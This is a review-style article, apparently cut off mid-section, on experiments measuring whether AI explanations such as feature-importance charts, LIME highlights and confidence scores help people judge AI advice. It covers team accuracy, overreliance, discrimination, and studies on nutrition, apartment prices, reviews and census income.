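# Do focused AI explanations improve human decisions? The experimental evidence

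## What an explanation is and how its effect on decisions is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer, called the AI advice, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a lender's software estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. A diagnostic model flags a skin lesion, and a dermatologist decides whether to biopsy it. An explanation is what the system displays with its advice to show why it gave that answer, such as a table of the factors that affected the answer, similar past cases, a rule, or a few sentences of text.

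People are interested in explanations because AI advice is sometimes wrong and most modern models are too complicated for anyone to follow their calculations directly. The hope is that people who can see the reasons for the advice will be able to accept advice that has good reasons behind it and reject the rest. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and that got 94% of unseen messages right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This gave people a reason to distrust the classifier despite its high accuracy.

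A loan officer with forty files on the desk has less time than a specialist inspecting a model at leisure. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help the officer too, and how much explanation to give. Two well-chosen reasons might help the officer more than twenty, or they might only make the advice easier to accept.

### One loan, explained twice

Take an invented loan application. The AI estimates a 41% risk of default, compared with an average of 20% across all applicants, and it advises refusal whenever the risk exceeds 33%. A feature-importance explanation displays how much each input pushed the AI towards its answer. A full one for this applicant might look like this:

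| Input | Applicant's value | Effect on estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as share of income | 46% | +14 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | +11 |
| Loan amount | €18,000 | +2 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | +1 |
| Housing | Rents | +1 |
| Loan purpose | Car | −1 |
| Savings | €3,500 | −2 |
| Income | €41,000 | −2 |
| Age of oldest account | 9 years | −3 |

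The effects add up to 21 points, the gap between the average risk and this applicant's. Effects calculated with SHAP, one of the two most common methods for producing such tables, always add up to this gap. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. It considers the different orders in which the inputs could be given to the model, measures how much the prediction changes as each input is added, and averages over the orders. Every input gets a share, however small, so a SHAP table is long unless a designer shortens it.

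LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, has a limit on length built in. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts of it, such as some of the words in a message, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME picks the weighted sum g that minimises

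Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f is the model, z runs over the altered copies, and π(z) grows as z gets closer to the original case. The sum g may have at most K non-zero weights, and those K weights are what the user sees, coloured to show which count for the answer and which against. In the paper's illustration a model predicts that a patient has flu: sneezing and headache count in favour, and the absence of fatigue counts against. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds of weights. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, and left open how large that is.

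The loan decision can also be explained in one sentence: the AI advises refusal because debt payments take up 46% of the applicant's income and the applicant missed two payments in the past year. This is a focused explanation, which shows or emphasises only some of the available reasons, chosen by a stated rule. The rule here is to keep any factor whose effect is larger than the 8 points by which the risk exceeds the limit, and only these two factors meet it.

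A loan officer can check those two facts against the file in a minute. The time and effort a person needs to check whether advice is right is called the verification cost, and a short explanation is meant to lower it. But the officer no longer sees that the AI gave the applicant credit for nine years of account history. The explanation also omits the savings figure of €3,500, which would matter a good deal if the applicant's bank statement shows €35,000.

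A designer can also focus an explanation without cutting the list, by keeping all nine rows and printing the two decisive ones in bold. The rest then remain available to an officer who wants them. When the explanation is running text, as it usually is from a language model, the designer can ask for two sentences instead of two paragraphs, which saves reading time but may leave out important reasons. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer, for example that it would have advised approval if debt payments were 35% of income. An officer can't work this out from the table, because subtracting a factor's share is not the same as running the model again on a changed application. All these designs make an explanation simpler in some sense, but a result about one may not apply to the others.

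### The standard experiment

To measure what an explanation does, researchers collect cases whose true answers they know and assign participants to three groups. One group decides alone, another receives AI advice, and the third receives the advice plus an explanation. The first group shows how well people decide unaided, and the difference between the other two shows what the explanation adds.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, followed this plan with a nutrition task. Their 102 participants, recruited online, judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 18 plates and the wrong one for 6. Participants who worked alone were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw the AI's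 answer without an explanation and 74% for those who also saw an explanation.

The explanations therefore added six points, but a participant who copied the AI on every plate would have scored 75%. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that a person gets right with AI advice. The usual goal is complementary performance, which means that team accuracy is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the AI alone. Human–AI teams rarely achieve this, according to a pooled analysis of 106 experiments cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

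Experiments differ in when the advice appears. In a concurrent design, participants see the case and the advice together. In a sequential design, they record their own answer, then see the advice and may revise. The sequential design lets researchers observe whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour and found that 20 used the sequential design. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent design, arguing that many real decisions involve no independent first answer and that people may cling to their first answer.

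Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can itself change the outcome, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer first. In data from Tejeda and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, final accuracy was lower when people answered first.

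### Four outcomes and one formula

Whatever the design, each decision on a two-choice task falls into one of four boxes.

| | Person's final decision agrees with the advice | Person's final decision differs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

Three rates summarise the table. Agreement with correct advice is the share of correct-advice cases in which the person's final decision matches the advice. Underreliance is the share of those cases in which it does not. Overreliance is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's final decision matches the advice.

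Write p for the AI's accuracy, a for agreement with correct advice and b for overreliance. A person can reach the right answer by agreeing with correct advice, which happens in p·a of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)·(1 − b) of them. So

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

If an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, raising both a and b by the same amount d, team accuracy changes by p·d − (1 − p)·d = d·(2p − 1). This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so accuracy rises even though people have learned nothing about which advice to trust. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow, with the same slope of 2p − 1.

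Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an explanation has helped people judge the advice better. The measure for that is discrimination, a − b, which is agreement with correct advice minus overreliance. If people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, and discrimination does not improve, the change is called deference.

In a made-up example, adding an explanation raises participants' agreement with correct advice from 85% to 93% and their agreement with wrong advice from 40% to 55%.

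| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice (a) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Overreliance (b) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination (a − b) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 72.5% | 69.0% |

The same behaviour counts as a success with the better AI and as a failure with the worse one, and the break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 65%. When the AI is 80% accurate, the team with explanations beats the AI alone by 3.4 points, while the team without explanations only ties with it. A team beats the AI on a two-choice task if it rejects wrong advice in more cases than it rejects right advice. The gap between those two counts can grow even while the team's discrimination falls.

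Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another, given the fullest display, also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. Team accuracy was 61.8% with the plain verdict and 66.9% with the fullest display. Agreement with correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but overreliance also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy alone would have made the fullest display look like a clear improvement, but discrimination, the gap between those two rates, barely differed, at 11.6 points with the plain verdict and 12.8 with the fullest display.

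Discrimination can be well above zero even when a participant ignores the advice. A participant who never looks at it and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is, will agree with 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. The resulting discrimination of 40 points comes only from knowing the task, so the figure is meaningful only in comparison with another group that faced the same cases.

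Sequential designs avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this across ten datasets, with tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. This 14-point gap reflects how people judged the advice itself, and it is small. The data also show that people can be stubborn, since participants rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

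Berger and colleagues express the same distinction through signal detection theory, a set of tools from psychology for studying how people distinguish signals from noise. They replace a − b with d′ = z(a) − z(b), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and add a separate number, c, for the general inclination to accept advice. In the made-up example above, d′ rises slightly from 1.29 to 1.35 even though a − b falls, because d′ gives more weight to gains close to 100%. The change in c is much larger, from −0.39 to −0.80, and a lower number means readier acceptance. Discrimination therefore fell by one measure and held steady by the other, but both show that people mostly just became more willing to accept advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar line between how often people follow the AI and how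 well they tell cases apart. Their benchmark is the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would earn on the same task.

### Why experiments contain so many AI errors

Researchers in these studies often deliberately use an AI that is wrong far more often than any system people would want to deploy. They do this because overreliance is the rate at which people follow the AI when it is wrong, so measuring it requires enough errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who judges 16 cases will see fewer than one error on average. Mishra and colleagues chose three listings with correct advice for every listing with wrong advice, so they could observe how people respond to a mistake in about 960 of 3,840 decisions.

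A team can also look better than it is when there are few cases. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases, and a person who cannot tell good advice from bad follows 7 of its 10 recommendations, chosen at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18.3% chance that this person will get more cases right than the AI.

When an experiment oversamples the AI's errors, the team accuracy it measures is not what the same people would achieve at work. The formula can correct for this. If the participants in the made-up example were advised by an AI that is right 95% of the time, their team accuracy would be 83.8% without explanations and 90.6% with them. The correction is rough because it assumes that a and b stay the same as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on highly skilled systems and too little on weaker ones.

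When an AI is much better than its users, they can do well by copying it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that a gain in accuracy from explanations may then reflect blind trust. Some researchers have therefore chosen tasks on which people and the AI do about equally well. Copying the AI on these tasks gains nothing over working alone, so a team that does clearly better than either the person or the AI alone must be choosing between their answers with some skill.

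### When there are more than two answers

The formula relies on a convenience of two-choice tasks: if the advice is wrong, rejecting it leaves only the right answer. A doctor who is choosing among five diagnoses has no such luck. She may see that the AI's suggestion is wrong and still settle on another wrong one. If r is the share of rejections of wrong advice that end in the right answer, the formula becomes

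team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)·r.

With p = 0.8, a = 0.85, b = 0.40 and r = 0.5, team accuracy drops from 80% to 74%. Deferring to the AI more often also raises accuracy by more, and at r = 0.5 an equal rise in a and b improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a third of the time. A gain in accuracy is therefore even weaker evidence of better judgment on tasks with many options. A study needs to report separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they then find the right answer.

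When the answer is a number, such as the price of a house, people can agree with the AI to different degrees. Researchers who ask for a first estimate can measure this with the weight of advice, which is the change from the person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the AI's figure. Reliance on open-ended text from a language model is harder to measure because there may be no single correct answer to score against. Raees and Papangelis found that research on reliance had concentrated on accept-or-reject decisions and had barely explored measures for generated text.

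### One word, several measures

Even on simple tasks, two studies that report "overreliance" may have measured different things. The broad definition considers only the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower one, counting overreliance only when people start with the right answer and then switch to follow wrong advice. It draws no conclusion about reliance when the first answer already matches the advice, because the person may have ignored the advice.

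The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose a participant gets wrong advice in 100 cases. Her first answer is right in 60 of them, but she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of those. In the other 40, she first gives the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. Her overreliance rate is 52% by the broad definition (52 of 100 cases) and 20% by the narrow one (12 of 60).

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the broad view and ten took the narrow view, which dates only from 2023. The other two asked whether the AI's influence on people was helpful or harmful. The most common measure was final accuracy, used in 16 studies, while 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, but that rate alone doesn't distinguish agreement with correct advice from agreement with incorrect advice. Twenty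 of the studies used lay participants, so most of the field's evidence on explained advice comes from people with no professional stake in the task.

### Why ratings and proxy tasks mislead

Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. Asking people whether they trust an AI and find its explanations helpful would be much easier than measuring reliance, but their answers may not match what they do. A clerk in a hurry may follow advice he distrusts, and another may trust the system but overrule it on a case she knows well.

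In the nutrition experiment, participants preferred the kind of explanation with which they did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Those who saw explanations were given ingredient lists in one half of the session and example photographs in the other. The lists showed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the photographs showed four plates it had classed as similar. Participants trusted the version with lists more, rating it 3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale, and 63% preferred it overall. But when the advice was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with lists, against 63% with photographs. When the advice was right, they did about equally well, at 81% with lists and 78% with photographs. Discrimination was therefore 29 points with lists and 41 with photographs. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, at roughly 73% and 74%. Only 65 people saw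 the explanations, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

They also tested another popular shortcut, the proxy task, in which participants predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. A new group of 183 people saw the same plates, were told the true fat content, and guessed the AI's answer from its explanation. In this group, 62% preferred the example photographs, reversing the earlier preference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this happened because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and these participants found the ingredient lists more demanding. People who only have to judge a plate of food can take the AI's advice without that study. Participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point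 difference in how well people coped with the AI's mistakes.

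## 2018–2020: Simpler models were easier to predict but not easier to correct

The idea that an AI system should use or show only a few factors is older than the experiments on it, and is based partly on the limits of human attention. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take in all of it at once. He noted the common claim that a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, is easier to interpret when it has few inputs. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues cite a well-known argument from 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can be a group. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of rows in an explanation is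 therefore only a rough guide to how demanding it is. Lage and colleagues also mention that longer explanations might help by pushing people to think more carefully.

The other reason comes from how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. In one of his examples, a short story about a fatal car crash contains a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. Readers who imagined how the crash might have been avoided tended to pick something unusual about that day, such as the driver's choice of a different route home. Similarly, people explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere,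 because oxygen is present at every launch. Miller also describes experiments in which irrelevant details weakened the effect of relevant ones. When people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme.

This research supports selecting reasons, but it doesn't show that the factors with the largest weights are the right ones to select. What people select depends on the question and on what the listener already knows, and a list of the top two factors ignores both. Many of the findings are about which explanations people give and like, and people can like a bad explanation. In one experiment that Miller reviews, people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by a single disease even when given figures showing that a combination of diseases was more likely. In another, on song recommendations, more complete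 explanations helped people understand the system better. The paper advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user, and Miller points out that the last aim conflicts with the other two.

### Predicting, choosing and correcting

A simple model might help a loan officer predict what it will advise for the next applicant. It might also help a manager choose which of two models will be more accurate on new applicants, or help an officer notice that a risk estimate of 41% is badly wrong for a particular applicant. Researchers often call all of this "interpretability", but an officer could learn to reproduce a model's arithmetic perfectly and never ask whether the answer makes sense.

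Lage and colleagues studied prediction and closely related tasks using a fictional system that recommended meals and medicines to aliens, so participants had no prior knowledge of the subject. The explanation was a set of if-then rules, which participants used to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a changed input would change the result. In the experiments on length, the rules ran to 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about a second to response time, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds, but neither had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty probably showed up as slower answers. A loan officer with forty files to review might put speed first. Participants also had only the rules to go by, so they could not have discovered that the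 rules were wrong.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

The main test of simplicity measured both prediction and correction in the same people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices, nearly all with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its workings (a clear model) or only its answer (a black box). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for every typical apartment, so the groups differed only in how the model looked.

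The smaller model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The larger model keeps these numbers and adds six more weights, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both models do well on ordinary apartments on New York's Upper West Side, where the data came from, but they add $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers used this weakness to produce large errors. A real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the formula gives $1.19 million. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which both models predict about $1.5 million.

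The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then priced twelve more without feedback. The two unusual apartments came last. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People predicted the clear two-feature model best and the clear eight-feature model worst, worse even than models whose workings they couldn't see. But being able to predict a model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On the ten typical apartments, final estimates were about as far from the model's price with the clear two-feature model as with the eight-feature black box. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. People said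 they were more confident in the clear two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this gap did not reappear in the second experiment. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates for typical apartments more accurate, since people who had its help did better than those who had no model but worse than the model alone.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings did worse than those who couldn't, with estimates that stayed closer to the inflated $1.5 million. This measures overreliance in dollars instead of as a share of cases. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model ended up further from the real price than people without one. The number of features in the model did not significantly affect how far people corrected the three-bathroom price. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features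 in the next two experiments either, and used only the two-feature model in the fourth.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people correct large errors less when the model was clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | About 1,000 | Own estimate before any mention of a model | No |
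| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's answer; a warning for half the participants | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The third experiment used the weight of advice to check whether the earlier measure had hidden a difference in how far people followed the models. It found no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, and labelling the black box a "human expert" also changed nothing. Unexpectedly, the clear models no longer did any harm on the unusual apartments.

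### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that people had overlooked the apartment's odd layout because they were busy with the model's numbers (the information overload hypothesis). They also suspected anchoring, in which a number already in view pulls a later estimate toward it. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they decided on a price. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed its high price fairly well, so they had a high number in front of them. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and the lower number happened to help them. In the third experiment, people instead saw the price they had given before they knew about any model.

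The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and with it this source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again corrected it less than those with the black box. Participants who saw the message corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant.

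This is good evidence that the visible workings drew attention away from the apartment. It is weaker evidence that people were overloaded with too many facts, because the clear model in this experiment had only two weights and a constant. A display of a model can hardly be shorter than that, and it still did harm. A message about the one fact that mattered did help. The researchers could provide it because they knew in advance which apartments the model would get wrong, but few real systems could produce such a message reliably. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases.

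The two-feature model also differs from a focused explanation in that it used only two features, whereas a focused explanation usually leaves out factors that affected the advice. Participants could see six facts about each apartment that the model did not use, and some may have thought the model too crude to follow.

### More explanation of a game-playing agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) kept the AI the same and varied how much explanation people got. The AI had learned to play a simple strategy game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At 14 points in the game, 124 people with no training in AI predicted which object on the map the AI would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the AI's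 calculations. A third saw bars that split the AI's predicted future score into types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A fourth saw both.

At three of the 14 points, participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw none made the best. One participant who saw both found it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". At every point, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

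Anderson and colleagues took this as a sign that people had too much information to cope with. Three points picked from 14 are weak evidence for that, especially with only about 30 people in each group, and the explanations seemed to help at some other points. At the end of the session, the people who had seen everything also gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who had seen no explanation. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. A shorter explanation might have made some of the predictions easier, but it could also have hidden this flaw.

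### Choosing the better of two models

Ribeiro and colleagues had reported that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, set a similar task for 796 people recruited online. Each participant made ten comparisons between two models that estimated Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both had to price listings in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of between 1 and 19 of its most important features.

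Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected how often people chose correctly. The estimated effect was 0.02 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. They argued that this result challenged using predictability as a stand-in for interpretability, since their participants and subject matter resembled those of the apartment experiments.

But the explanations helped little at any length. One group saw a placebo chart of random importance scores and chose correctly 54.8% of the time. Groups with real explanations were right between 50.9% and 61.6% of the time, depending on the method. SHAP did best, beating the placebo by about nine points on one version of the data and three on the other. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with the placebo picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against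 this. If people learn little from a chart, adding or removing bars can't make much difference, so the result is only weak evidence against shorter explanations.

### From predicting the model to catching its errors

By 2020 it was hard to defend testing how well people could predict a model's output as a substitute for testing their other abilities. In the apartment experiments, simpler models were easier to predict but not easier to correct. In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, how well people predicted the AI's output did not show which explanation would leave them worse off when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also warned that people might ignore a demanding explanation and that a simple one might not give them enough evidence to decide well.

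Later research focused mainly on helping people catch individual errors without rejecting good advice. Researchers who returned to the idea of showing less, for example by greying out irrelevant words, studied its effect on people's decisions. Miller's view of the field also changed. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he wrote that explained recommendations had little effect on decision-making, with some exceptions, and he named overreliance and underreliance as the two main problems.

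## 2019–2024: Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong advice

Explanations are meant to help people reject bad advice, usually by showing that the reasons for it are odd. A feature-importance chart could also warn people when no input stands out, which suggests that the AI had little evidence for its advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) described this kind of warning in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested it on people making decisions with an AI.

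In 2019 Lai and Tan asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those who saw the AI's answers and explanations were right about 75% of the time. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better to copy it on every review. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations had made people accept the AI's answers more often whether they were right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared results from seven earlier experiments, including the ones on nutrition and apartment prices, and found that in all of them the AI alone had done better than people working with it.

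### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, and it got 65% of the LSAT questions right.

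This made the test fairer, because people could not beat their own accuracy by copying the AI, and equally accurate partners have more to gain from catching each other's mistakes. If a person who is right on 85% of reviews and an AI that is right on 84% made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right on about 98%. An explanation that exposes errors could therefore improve accuracy substantially. Participants also had a reason to look for errors, since they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

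Even here, deference could raise accuracy. By the accuracy formula, if people agreed ten percentage points more often with both the AI's right and wrong advice on the reviews, their accuracy would rise by about seven points.

### Reasons for one answer or for two

Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. One group saw nothing more, which made it the baseline for testing whether explanations helped beyond the confidence figure. A second group also saw highlights on the words that LIME had found most influential for the AI's answer, a focused explanation that leaves out all the evidence against it. A third group saw the evidence for and against the answer highlighted in two different colours.

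The researchers also designed an adaptive display that highlighted reasons for only the AI's answer when the AI was more confident than usual, and reasons for both answers when it was less confident. In another version, one researcher replaced LIME's highlights with a single convincing phrase for each side. No automatic method could explain the LSAT answers reasonably, so a researcher wrote all of those explanations. Each was at most two sentences long, and the arguments for wrong options had the same tone as those for right ones.

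About 100 people took part in each condition. The table shows their average accuracy, using approximate figures from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Person with AI answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
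| … plus reasons for the AI's answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| … plus reasons for two answers | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| … plus adaptive reasons from LIME | 88% | 92% | – |
| … plus adaptive reasons from a researcher | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

Every kind of team did better than either the people or the AI working alone, which teams in earlier experiments had failed to do. But no explanation helped significantly more than showing just the AI's answer and confidence figure. Whether the explanation showed one side or both made no significant difference.

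### When the AI was wrong

Two opposite effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. On a two-choice task such as the beer reviews, this means they agreed more often with both correct and wrong advice.

For book reviews, by contrast, reasons for the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot. Participants learned the true answer after every review, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases and might have become warier of it. When asked how they had used the AI, 30% of the book-review participants whose answers the researchers analysed said they had mostly ignored it, compared with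 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

The evidence on wrong advice comes from few cases. The AI was wrong on eight reviews in each set and on seven LSAT questions, and every participant saw the same ones. The results for beer and books might differ only because of which eight reviews the AI got wrong in each set.

The adaptive display partly worked as intended. When the AI was less confident, people who saw reasons on both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw reasons for its answer alone, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Accuracy was hard to improve this way because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set on which it was less confident. If people agreed with it ten percentage points less often on all 25, they would lose 1.8 correct decisions and avoid only 0.7 wrong ones. To improve accuracy, the display would have to reduce agreement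 with wrong advice by more than two and a half times as much as agreement with right advice. On the LSAT this was harder still, because a person who rejected the AI's answer had to choose among three others.

Among beer-review participants, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a researcher found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups' accuracy differed by only half a percentage point. The researchers also analysed comments from participants who had seen explanations. Of these participants, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only about 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review faster. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should help people judge the AI's reasoning, and that methods designed to find the most convincing reasons may have the wrong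 goal.

### Confidence scores against feature charts

A confidence score is shorter than a list of reasons, and it estimates how likely the advice is to be right. Zhang and colleagues compared one with a full feature-importance explanation. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered on their own first, then chose between their answer and the AI's. The researchers included many cases on which the AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. Participants alone were right 65% of the time.

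In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right on similar cases. They relied on the AI much more when its confidence was high, whereas the other half relied on it about equally at every confidence level. Seeing the AI's confidence therefore helped people decide when to follow it, but didn't make their final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so their own answers were no better than the AI's. When the AI was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already and had little to correct.

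In the second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart with a bar for each of the eight facts instead of a confidence score. Like people who had seen no explanation, they switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was confident as when it was unsure. Their accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 70% for people who saw only the AI's answer. With nine people in each group, a gap that size can easily arise by chance. The two experiments give fairly good evidence that confidence scores affect when people rely on an AI, but little evidence about the charts' effect.

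### The prediction helped more clearly than its explanation

In a larger experiment, published in 2021 as *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested 300 people. Half made the same kind of income prediction from census data. The other half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for US courts. For each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's answer, and 50 saw the answer with an explanation.

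The explanation was an anchor, a short rule that names certain facts. If those facts stay the same, changing the others should not affect the AI's answer. An anchor is therefore a focused explanation, and it selects reasons more strictly than a method that shows those with the largest weights.

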